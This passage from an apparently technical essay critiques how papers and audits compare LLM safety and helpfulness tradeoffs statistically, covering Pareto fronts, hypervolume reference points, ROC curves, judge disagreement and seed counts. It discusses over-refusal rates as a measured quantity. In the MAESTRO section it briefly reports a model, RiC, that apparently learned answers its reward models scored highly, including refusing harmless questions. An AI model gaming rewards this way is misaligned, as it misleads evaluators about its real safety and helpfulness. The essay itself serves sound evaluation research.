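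These percentages reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. They don't include variation from retraining the models or sampling new answers, because each version was trained once and gave one answer per prompt at temperature 0. They also treat the judge's labels as fixed, although the judge disagreed with human annotators on about 10% of 513 audited answers, and two of the versions were only one answer apart on HarmBench. For AgentHarm, resampling the tasks one at a time instead of in groups of four would make the front seem more stable than it is.

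An evaluator can avoid the kinks by keeping all the predeclared settings instead of selecting a front in every replicate. Keeping dominated settings doesn't change the set of goals that a model attains. Before the test, the evaluator pairs each setting of B with a setting of A that should cover it. The leads within these fixed pairs are differences between averages, which have no kinks, so the bootstrap works given enough prompts.

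In this invented example, each model answers 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The brackets give one-sided 95% lower bounds.

| Settings compared | A's lead in safety | A's lead in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 3.0 (1.4) | 2.5 (0.7) |
| middle | 4.0 (2.2) | 2.0 (0.5) |
| permissive | 5.0 (2.9) | 0.5 (−0.6) |

A leads in every comparison, but the last bound is below zero, so the evaluator can't claim that A covers all of B. If the evaluator had set a one-point margin in advance, A would have passed. This is another intersection-union test, so the six comparisons need no correction.

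With fixed pairs, a bad choice can hide a real advantage. An evaluator with no basis for choosing can use some of the prompts to pick the pairs and the rest to test them. Fang and Santos instead modify the bootstrap to estimate separately how the function behaves near the kink. When the function is the larger of two scores, this involves deciding how close the scores must be to count as tied.

### Sampling until the front is known

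An evaluator can keep collecting data until the front is certain enough, instead of measuring its uncertainty after the test. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) proposes such a method for arenas, where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each vote concerns one objective, such as mathematics or coding. The goal is to find the *strict front*, which contains every model that no other model beats on all objectives.

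The method, called VB-EGE, works in phases:

1. For every undecided model and every objective, collect votes against opponents drawn at random from all the other models. The model's average win rate is its score on that objective. In the statistical model that Shan and colleagues assume, ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by true quality.
2. Calculate a gap for each undecided model. For a model that looks dominated, the gap is the smallest margin by which its strongest rival beats it on any objective. For a model that looks undominated, the gap measures how far it is from being dominated, and also whether it is still needed to rule out others.
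3. If the largest gap exceeds a threshold based on the remaining uncertainty, accept or reject that model and recalculate the gaps for the rest. Repeat until no gap is large enough.
4. Start another phase with about four times as many votes per model. Stop when only one undecided model remains, and accept it.

At an error level of 5%, the method returns exactly the right front with at least 95% probability. The number of votes it needs grows with the inverse square of the gaps, so halving a gap requires about four times as many. Shan and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case. They also tested the method by redrawing votes from three real arena datasets. It found the front defined by each full dataset in all 100 trials, and the alternatives needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many votes.

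The guarantee requires many votes when models are close. With 20 candidates, two objectives and the default constants, the method cannot decide a model with a gap of 7 percentage points in win rate until the fifth phase, by which time each undecided model has received about 23,000 votes per objective. If two models tie exactly, a gap can be zero and the method may never stop. Using strict dominance reduces this problem, because a model that equals another on one objective stays on the front.

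The same elimination procedure works for safety and helpfulness rates if the evaluator replaces each vote with a yes-or-no label for one setting's answer to a new prompt. The prompts have to come from a large supply, because redrawing from a small benchmark would only identify the front for that benchmark. To compare models A and B, the evaluator can pool all their settings. If the strict front contains none of B's settings, A strictly dominates B, because each of B's settings is worse on both axes than one of A's settings on the front.

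Related methods use a fixed evaluation budget as efficiently as possible, without guaranteeing a chosen confidence level. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, used them to choose instructions for summarising text. The selected instructions recovered more than 90% of the true front's hypervolume, compared with less than 90% for simpler methods.

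### When one refusal threshold traces the curve

A special case has its own well-developed tests. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3-8B to begin each answer with a marker for either refusing or responding. The probability of the refusal marker acts as a score for each prompt. The model refuses if the score is above a threshold T, which the user can change without retraining. If safety is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses,

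safety = share of harmful prompts with a score above T

helpfulness = share of harmless prompts with a score of at most T

These are the sensitivity and specificity of refusal as a test for harmful prompts. Plotting one against the other for every T gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Jain and colleagues call theirs a "Pareto frontier". Raising T can only turn refusals into answers, so safety never rises and helpfulness never falls.

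The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose four harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.8125. The front is {(100, 50), (75, 75), (50, 100)}, and its hypervolume from the reference point (0, 0) is 8,125, or 81.25% of the square. When no scores tie, the AUC equals the hypervolume as a fraction of the square, so a higher AUC can't establish that one front is better than another.

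A curve from steering is not necessarily an ROC curve, because stronger steering can change which prompts the model is most likely to refuse. A system with two thresholds produces a different curve for each value of the second threshold. *RISA* (2026), which inspects a model's initial response before deciding whether to refuse, held one threshold at 0.15 while varying the other.

DeLong's test is the standard test for comparing two AUCs on the same prompts. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that it divides the difference in AUC by a standard error based on comparisons between positive and negative cases, here harmful and harmless prompts. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* stresses that the test assumes the two models are already trained and fixed, as they are here.

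The free program pROC offers this test and several others. In *pROC*, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) compared two predictors of recovery in 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. Their purpose required high specificity, so they focused on specificities between 90% and 100%, where the areas under the two curves were 3.1% and 3.0% (p = 0.8). They disregarded the difference that a permutation test found between the whole curves (p = 0.004), which came at least partly from the other end, where sensitivity was above 90%. A developer who will tolerate at most 10% over-refusal should likewise compare the curves only in that range.

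If the limit on over-refusal is fixed, pROC can compare the two models' safety at that limit, re-estimating the threshold in every replicate. If the threshold is fixed instead, both safety and helpfulness are uncertain, and Robin and colleagues warn against reporting an interval for only one.

Many finished models have no threshold that an evaluator can reach, so each has only one point. Zhang and colleagues use *signal detection theory* to separate movement along an ROC curve from a change of curve. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then

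separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised H from 90.1% to 96.8% and F from 40.0% to 74.1%. The threshold fell by 0.73, so the model refused much more readily. The separation fell from about 1.54 to 1.21, so the model also distinguished the two kinds of request less well. The calculation assumes that refusal scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for both kinds of request, and one point per model is not enough to check this.

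## What published safety-helpfulness comparisons support

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives one point per finished model, so its conclusions depend on the prompts and the judges. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B appears to dominate Llama-3-8B. Qwen refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts, compared with 11.12% for Llama, and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the harmful prompts, compared with 0.30%. The difference in refusals is very large, but the difference in harmful answers is a single answer.

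### One harmful answer against two

The audit's version of OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts but only 655 harmful ones. Of those 655, 0.16% is about 1 prompt and 0.30% is about 2. The table gives approximate counts for the same two models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Harmful answers, Llama | Harmful answers, Qwen | Harmless prompts refused, Llama | Harmless prompts refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
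| OR-Bench | 2 of 655 | 1 of 655 | 8,936 of 80,359 | 643 of 80,359 |
| ToxiGen | 63 of 125,672 | 13 of 125,672 | 21,400 of 125,279 | 4,160 of 125,279 |
| XSTest | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 19 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

On OR-Bench, the gap in over-refusal is about 90 standard errors. For the harmful answers, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. If the true rates were one and two in 655, an evaluator would need about 12,000 harmful prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

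The OR-Bench data support a weaker claim. Qwen gave one harmful answer in 655, so its true rate is at most 0.72% at the 95% confidence level. Llama's rate can't be below zero, so Qwen's is at most 0.72 points higher on prompts of this kind. If the judge is right, a developer who had set a one-point safety margin in advance could conclude that Qwen refuses far fewer harmless prompts than Llama and is no more than one point less safe.

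The same problem affects much of the safety ranking. Nine of the models gave between zero and three harmful answers on OR-Bench, and no two of them differ significantly under Fisher's test. A model would need at least five harmful answers to be significantly less safe than one with none, even in a one-sided test. Al Hasan and Biswas report an interval of ±0.00 for each model with no harmful answers, but an exact bound allows a true rate of up to 0.46% on OR-Bench and 1.5% on the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest.

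ToxiGen, a large machine-generated collection of statements about demographic groups, has enough harmful prompts to make sampling error small. Qwen's lead on it is only 0.04 percentage points, but that is more than four standard errors, even after allowing for rounding in the published rates. The judge alone could produce this lead by wrongly flagging four more safe answers per 10,000 from Llama than from Qwen.

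The XSTest counts in the table don't match the published percentages. Every XSTest rate in the audit is a multiple of 1/450, although the benchmark has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, so Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have divided both counts by the total number of prompts. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the harmless prompts instead of the reported 4.22%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 28% of the harmful ones instead of 12.44%. The corrected DeepSeek figure is close to its 29.71% on OR-Bench. The correction doesn't change the order of models on either axis, but it matters when checking a model against a fixed target.

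### How far the two judges disagreed

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B each labelled the answers in the audit. Their over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, and their individual over-refusal labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356, so one judge's rates explain about 13% of the variance in the other's.

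On ToxiGen, the two judges gave Llama-3.1-8B similar over-refusal rates, 8.61% and 8.71%, but harmful compliance rates of 0.11% and 1.12%, or roughly 140 and 1,400 harmful answers. The gap in harmful compliance is about 25 times Qwen-2.5-7B's lead over Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or added a disclaimer, which different models are likely to produce at different rates.

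Al Hasan and Biswas chose the Llama judge for their main results. To support this choice, one of them inspected 50 XSTest answers on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers can't both be right if the human and the judges used the same labels. The human would have agreed with both judges on at least 38 answers, so the judges would have agreed with each other on those. The audit's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest. The check may have used coarser labels than the comparison, but it isn't good evidence that either judge is accurate on harm. Good evidence would require human labels for a random sample of each model's answers to harmful prompts.

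### Patterns across the whole set of models

The audit's broadest conclusion is that over-refusal and harmful compliance are independent, with a correlation of −0.03 across 21 models. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the data are consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same developer.

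One model also has a large effect on the result. Airavata-7B, a model for Hindi, refused 40.70% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. Recalculating the OR-Bench correlation from all 22 models in the audit's full results gives −0.02. Without Airavata it is −0.38, which would mean that models that refuse more tend to be safer. This correlation isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.09), but a result that depends on including one unusual model is weak evidence that safety and helpfulness don't trade off.

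The audit also concludes that refusal is stable within a family of models, so one release represents the others fairly well. The ToxiGen results for Qwen are consistent with this: the three generations refused 3.24%, 2.67% and 3.32% of the harmless prompts. But the three Llama generations refused 6.62%, 17.08% and 8.61%, and the audit's text mentions only the first and last of these figures. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate would have been a poor guide to that of the next release. The formal test of whether the two families differ gave p-values of 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance, with three models per family.

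### A new baseline can change the ranking

Papers that propose new alignment methods usually measure whole fronts and rank them by hypervolume. *Which Preferences to Train On?* presents MAESTRO, which trains one model to follow weights written in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, a second process shifts the weights towards the combinations the model currently handles worst. Changing the weights in the prompt traces a front, and reward models score the harmlessness and helpfulness of the responses.

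As described earlier, the paper places its reference point a tenth of the range below the worst score on each axis. Since that worst score can come from any method in the comparison, one method's hypervolume depends on its competitors. For the two example fronts,

A = {(90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 85)}

B = {(88, 58), (78, 74), (60, 90)}

the rule gives the reference point (57, 54.8). Now add a third method, C, with the single point (10, 80). It is a poor baseline, because A's (70, 85) and B's (60, 90) both strictly dominate it. But the safety scores now run from 10 to 90, so the reference point moves to 10 − 8 = 2 on that axis.

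| Methods compared | Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (57, 54.8) | 647 | 483 |
| A, B and C | (2, 54.8) | 2,308 | 2,419 |

A leads B by 34% before C is added and trails it by 5% afterwards, although nobody has changed or retested A or B. Any baseline with a safety score below about 30% would reverse the order if its helpfulness lay within the existing range. An unaligned starting model could easily score that low. Fixing the reference point in advance, at the lowest safety and helpfulness a developer would consider, prevents this.

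*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) rescales each axis so that the worst score of any method becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, then sets the reference point at −0.1 on every axis. In the original units, this is a tenth of the range below the worst score.

Rescaling by the range also affects scores that need no reference point. Suppose one model scores 80% for safety and 60% for helpfulness, another scores 70% and 75%, and a user averages each model's rescaled scores. If the scores in the study run from 60% to 90% for safety and from 50% to 90% for helpfulness, the second model has the higher average, 0.479 to 0.458. If the study adds a baseline that scores 10% for helpfulness and leaves the safety range unchanged, a point of helpfulness counts half as much after rescaling, and the first model has the higher average, 0.646 to 0.573.

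In Kong and colleagues' comparison on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, one setting of a baseline called RiC changed the rescaled scores of every other method. They ran RiC once, and at that setting it had the highest scores of any method for both harmlessness and humour, which fixed the top of both scales. The result may be real or a fault in that run. RiC's scores at neighbouring settings were much lower in places, and Kong and colleagues describe its behaviour on another task as irregular. The result conflicts with their statement that their own method had the best curve for harmlessness and humour.

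### Five seeds for MAESTRO

*Which Preferences to Train On?* reports the mean and standard deviation of each score over five seeds. The table compares MAESTRO with Bone Soups, which merges the weights of several specialised models and has the highest hypervolume of the baselines.

| Task | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.590 ± 0.221 | 9.475 ± 0.107 | 10.2 |
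| Humour and helpfulness | 8.867 ± 0.279 | 6.976 ± 0.373 | 9.1 |
| Quality and faithfulness of summaries | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.2 |

For the first two tasks, we can work out the result of a rank test without the individual runs. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so on harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's worst run had a hypervolume of at least 10.15 and Bone Soups' best had at most 9.69. Every MAESTRO run therefore had a higher hypervolume than every Bone Soups run, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.008. That remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four baselines in the hypervolume table, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

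The third result is a tie. The paper reports that MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. This is true of the means, but the difference on the third pair isn't evidence of an advantage. If the true difference were 0.008, an evaluator would need more than 1,200 seeds per method to have a good chance of detecting it.

On the summarisation task, the ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. Panacea, a baseline that builds the weights into the model's parameters, has the lowest hypervolume of the five methods, at 0.790, but the highest *inner product*, at 0.670, compared with 0.604 for MAESTRO. The inner product is the sum of the two rewards, weighted as the user asked and averaged over the settings, so it measures how well a method serves users who ask for particular weights.

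The clear gains on the other tasks all come from methods that start from one pretrained model, LLaMA-2-7B. If each of the five seeds repeated the whole training procedure, these gains support the claim that MAESTRO usually gives a higher hypervolume than the baseline on that model. Hypervolume alone can't establish that MAESTRO's fronts dominate the baseline's, but publishing the 11 points from every run would let readers check.

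A second issue is what the axes measure. The harmlessness reward model for one dataset, HH-RLHF, gives high scores for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yoghurt. A model can therefore raise its harmlessness score on that dataset by over-refusing, which wouldn't raise the safety score used in audits. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found this fault by rescoring the same answers with different reward models, which penalised those refusals. MAESTRO stayed ahead under the new scores, but RiC fell far behind. RiC seems to have learned to give answers that its original reward models scored highly, so its earlier position was weak evidence of its helpfulness or safety.

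### Three seeds for two methods and one for the rest

Kong and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Soups, combines specialised models, called experts, in proportions that vary from layer to layer. An evolutionary algorithm produces small networks that set the proportions, and the user's preference weights determine which network is used. Kong and colleagues ran this method and Rewarded Soups, which averages the experts' parameters, with three seeds each, and ran the other methods once.

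For one objective score, an exact test comparing three runs with a single run can't give a p-value below 0.25, because there are only four ways to choose which run is the single one. The comparison with Rewarded Soups has three runs of each method, but its smallest possible two-sided p-value is still 0.10, as explained earlier. Comparisons with the single-run methods therefore rely on an assumption about how much those methods would vary between runs.

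Kong and colleagues argue that the variation in scores is smaller than the gaps between methods. On BeaverTails, a set of often harmful questions, their method's average weighted score was 0.7757, with a standard deviation of 0.0011. The nearest baseline, MOD, which combines the experts' predictions for each next word, scored 0.7513. The gap is 22 of their method's standard deviations, which would be convincing if MOD's score varied as little. But in the MAESTRO experiments, the standard deviation of hypervolume differed between methods by a factor of almost four on one task and more than five on another.

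The three seeds used for Evolutionary Soups may also leave out an important source of noise, the training of the expert models being merged. The method's hypervolume had a standard deviation of only 0.16% of its mean, compared with 0.9% to 4.1% for the five methods in the MAESTRO experiments on harmlessness and helpfulness. The published settings for Evolutionary Soups list the seeds under text generation, and the merging methods share the same trained experts. If the experts weren't retrained for each seed, the small deviation reflects only noise from the later steps. Sharing experts makes the comparison between merging methods fairer, but the gap between methods could change with different experts, and testing this requires training several sets of them.

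Kong and colleagues also chose settings differently for their own method than for the baselines. For each set of weights, they picked the best match from their method's evolved front, but they gave each baseline only the setting labelled with those weights, even if another of its settings would have scored higher. With equal weights on helpfulness and safety, MOD's designated setting scored 0.4626. MOD's most helpful setting has a helpfulness score of 0.9835, so it would score at least 0.4918 even if its safety score were zero.

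Using MOD's most helpful setting wherever it scores better would raise MOD's average over the 11 sets of weights by at least 0.005, a fifth of the gap between the two methods. Choosing among all of MOD's settings could close more of the gap. The remaining advantage may well be real, but the published comparison mixes the effect of a better front with the effect of a better way of choosing settings from it. An evaluator should separate these effects by choosing every method's settings on one set of prompts and scoring them on another.

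### Single results for UniARM and MI-EPO

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, train a small reward model that guides a larger, unchanged language model as it writes each word. They compare it mainly with PARM, an earlier method of the same kind. Both have the same number of trainable parameters and the same training settings, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the new design. But Xie and colleagues report one hypervolume per method, with no repeated seeds, intervals or significance tests, and they don't give the reference point's coordinates.

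We can't calculate how much UniARM's results vary between runs, but we can estimate how much variation would matter. The MAESTRO experiments suggest a standard deviation of roughly 1% to 4% of the hypervolume. If UniARM and PARM results varied independently with a standard deviation of 2%, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 2.8%. With 4%, it would be about 5.7%. The table divides each reported gain by both figures.

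| Comparison | Gain in hypervolume | Standard errors, if runs vary by 2% | Standard errors, if runs vary by 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniARM over PARM, safety task | 18.5% | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| The same, guiding a model with 65 billion parameters | 9.1% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| UniARM over PARM, assistant task with humour | 5.4% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| UniARM with and without an extra term in its training objective | 4.6% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

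The first gain is probably larger than the noise, but the last two could easily be due to chance. The calculation uses noise estimates from other methods and tasks, so it can't replace repeated runs. It also uses the percentages as reported, although they would change with the reference point.

Xie and colleagues use the same reward models to label the training data and to score the final answers, so the results show that UniARM improves the scores it was trained to improve. Rescoring the answers with other reward models, as in the MAESTRO experiments, would test whether the improvement extends beyond those scores.

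Xie and colleagues also use individual answers to argue that PARM follows the user's weights less reliably than UniARM. For one prompt, PARM's helpfulness score rose from 4.63 to 7.68 when the weight on helpfulness fell from 1.0 to 0.9. But UniARM's score on the same prompt also rose, from −0.36 to 0.96 to 2.67, as the weight fell from 0.6 to 0.4. The score of a single answer can move in either direction by chance. To measure control over the tradeoff, an evaluator would need to average scores over many prompts at each setting and count how often they moved in the wrong direction.

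*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* reports a 68.8% gain in hypervolume for its method, MI-EPO. Run-to-run variation of 4% couldn't plausibly explain a gain that large, but the fronts could still cross. A and B cross, yet A's hypervolume is almost 60% higher than B's if the reference point lies just below (60, 58). Even a claim about hypervolume alone would require several training runs of each method and a fixed reference point.

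### A study that found no clear improvement

A failure to find a better Pareto front needs as much scrutiny as a claim to have found one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* found no clear Pareto improvements, even from training for safety and helpfulness together. Its results fell near a single line, with safety lower where helpfulness was higher.

The line's R² of 0.77 leaves 23% of the variance unexplained. If we use safety to predict helpfulness, the typical distance from the line is √0.23 ≈ 0.48 times the standard deviation of helpfulness across all configurations. If that standard deviation is 10 points, individual results scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Even if we knew the line exactly, one new result would have to lie about 8 points above it to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The true improvement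 would have to be about 12 points to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

A training method that raised helpfulness by 5 points at the same level of safety would therefore usually go undetected, although many developers would want it. If the scatter comes from independent variation between training runs, averaging five runs of the new method would lower the improvement needed for an 80% chance of detection from 12 points to about 5. Repeating the runs would also show how much of the scatter is noise, which a single run of each configuration can't do, so that a real improvement could be distinguished from a lucky seed.

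The high R² doesn't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable either. If a study includes agents trained only for safety and agents trained only for helpfulness, their widely separated results can produce a high R² even if some methods in between score several points better than others. The fitted line also passes through the middle of the results rather than along the Pareto front, so some configurations lie above it and may dominate others that lie below.

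The study is good evidence that gains in safety generally came with losses in helpfulness across the methods tested. To conclude that joint training offers no useful improvement, a researcher would have to say in advance how large a useful improvement would be, then show that the interval for the gain excludes an improvement that large.

### Attainment functions are missing

The MAESTRO, Evolutionary Soups and UniARM papers don't use attainment functions. MO-CAPO and HW-GPT-Bench do use them for language models, but for tradeoffs that don't involve safety.

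The MAESTRO experiments may already contain the necessary data. If each of the five seeds is a separate training run, the 11 settings measured with each seed form a front, and five fronts per method are enough for an empirical attainment function (EAF) and a permutation test. That test would be significant only if all five of one method's runs attained some goal and none of the other's did. Less separation would be enough for a goal chosen in advance. If all five MAESTRO runs attained it and only one baseline run did, Fisher's one-sided p-value would be 0.024.

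Such a goal would be hard to choose because the axes are currently reward scores in arbitrary units. A developer can require a model to refuse at most 5% of harmless prompts, but has no obvious reason to require a helpfulness reward of 1.2. Measuring refusal and harmful compliance rates for the same fronts would make the goals meaningful. This would require new labels but no new training, as long as the researchers had saved the answers and the test included both harmful and harmless prompts.

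### Claims and the evidence they need

The numbers of runs in this table are for comparing two recipes at the 5% level. Comparing more recipes takes more runs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One finished model refuses fewer harmless prompts than another | The same harmless prompts for both models, and a judge whose refusal labels match human labels for both |
| One finished model is safer than another | Enough harmful prompts to distinguish their harmful compliance rates, and separate estimates of the judge's errors for each model |
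| One finished model is more helpful and at most slightly less safe | A significant lead in helpfulness, and a bound on the loss of safety that stays within a margin set in advance |
| One finished model's front covers another's | Settings paired in advance, with every difference on both axes inside the margin after allowing for error |
| One recipe usually gives a higher hypervolume | A reference point and settings fixed in advance, with at least four training runs of each recipe |
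| Two recipes produce different fronts | All the points from at least four runs of each recipe, and a permutation test that keeps each run together |
| One recipe is more likely to attain a certain goal | A goal named in advance, and a significant difference in the number of runs that attain it |
| One recipe is more likely to attain every goal in a range | A significant lead at every goal in the range, which may take ten or more runs of each recipe |
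| One recipe is better across pretrained models | Both recipes applied to a varied sample of pretrained models, at least six if there is one run of each recipe per model |
| A new recipe offers no useful improvement | A minimum useful gain set in advance, and enough runs to rule out a gain that large |
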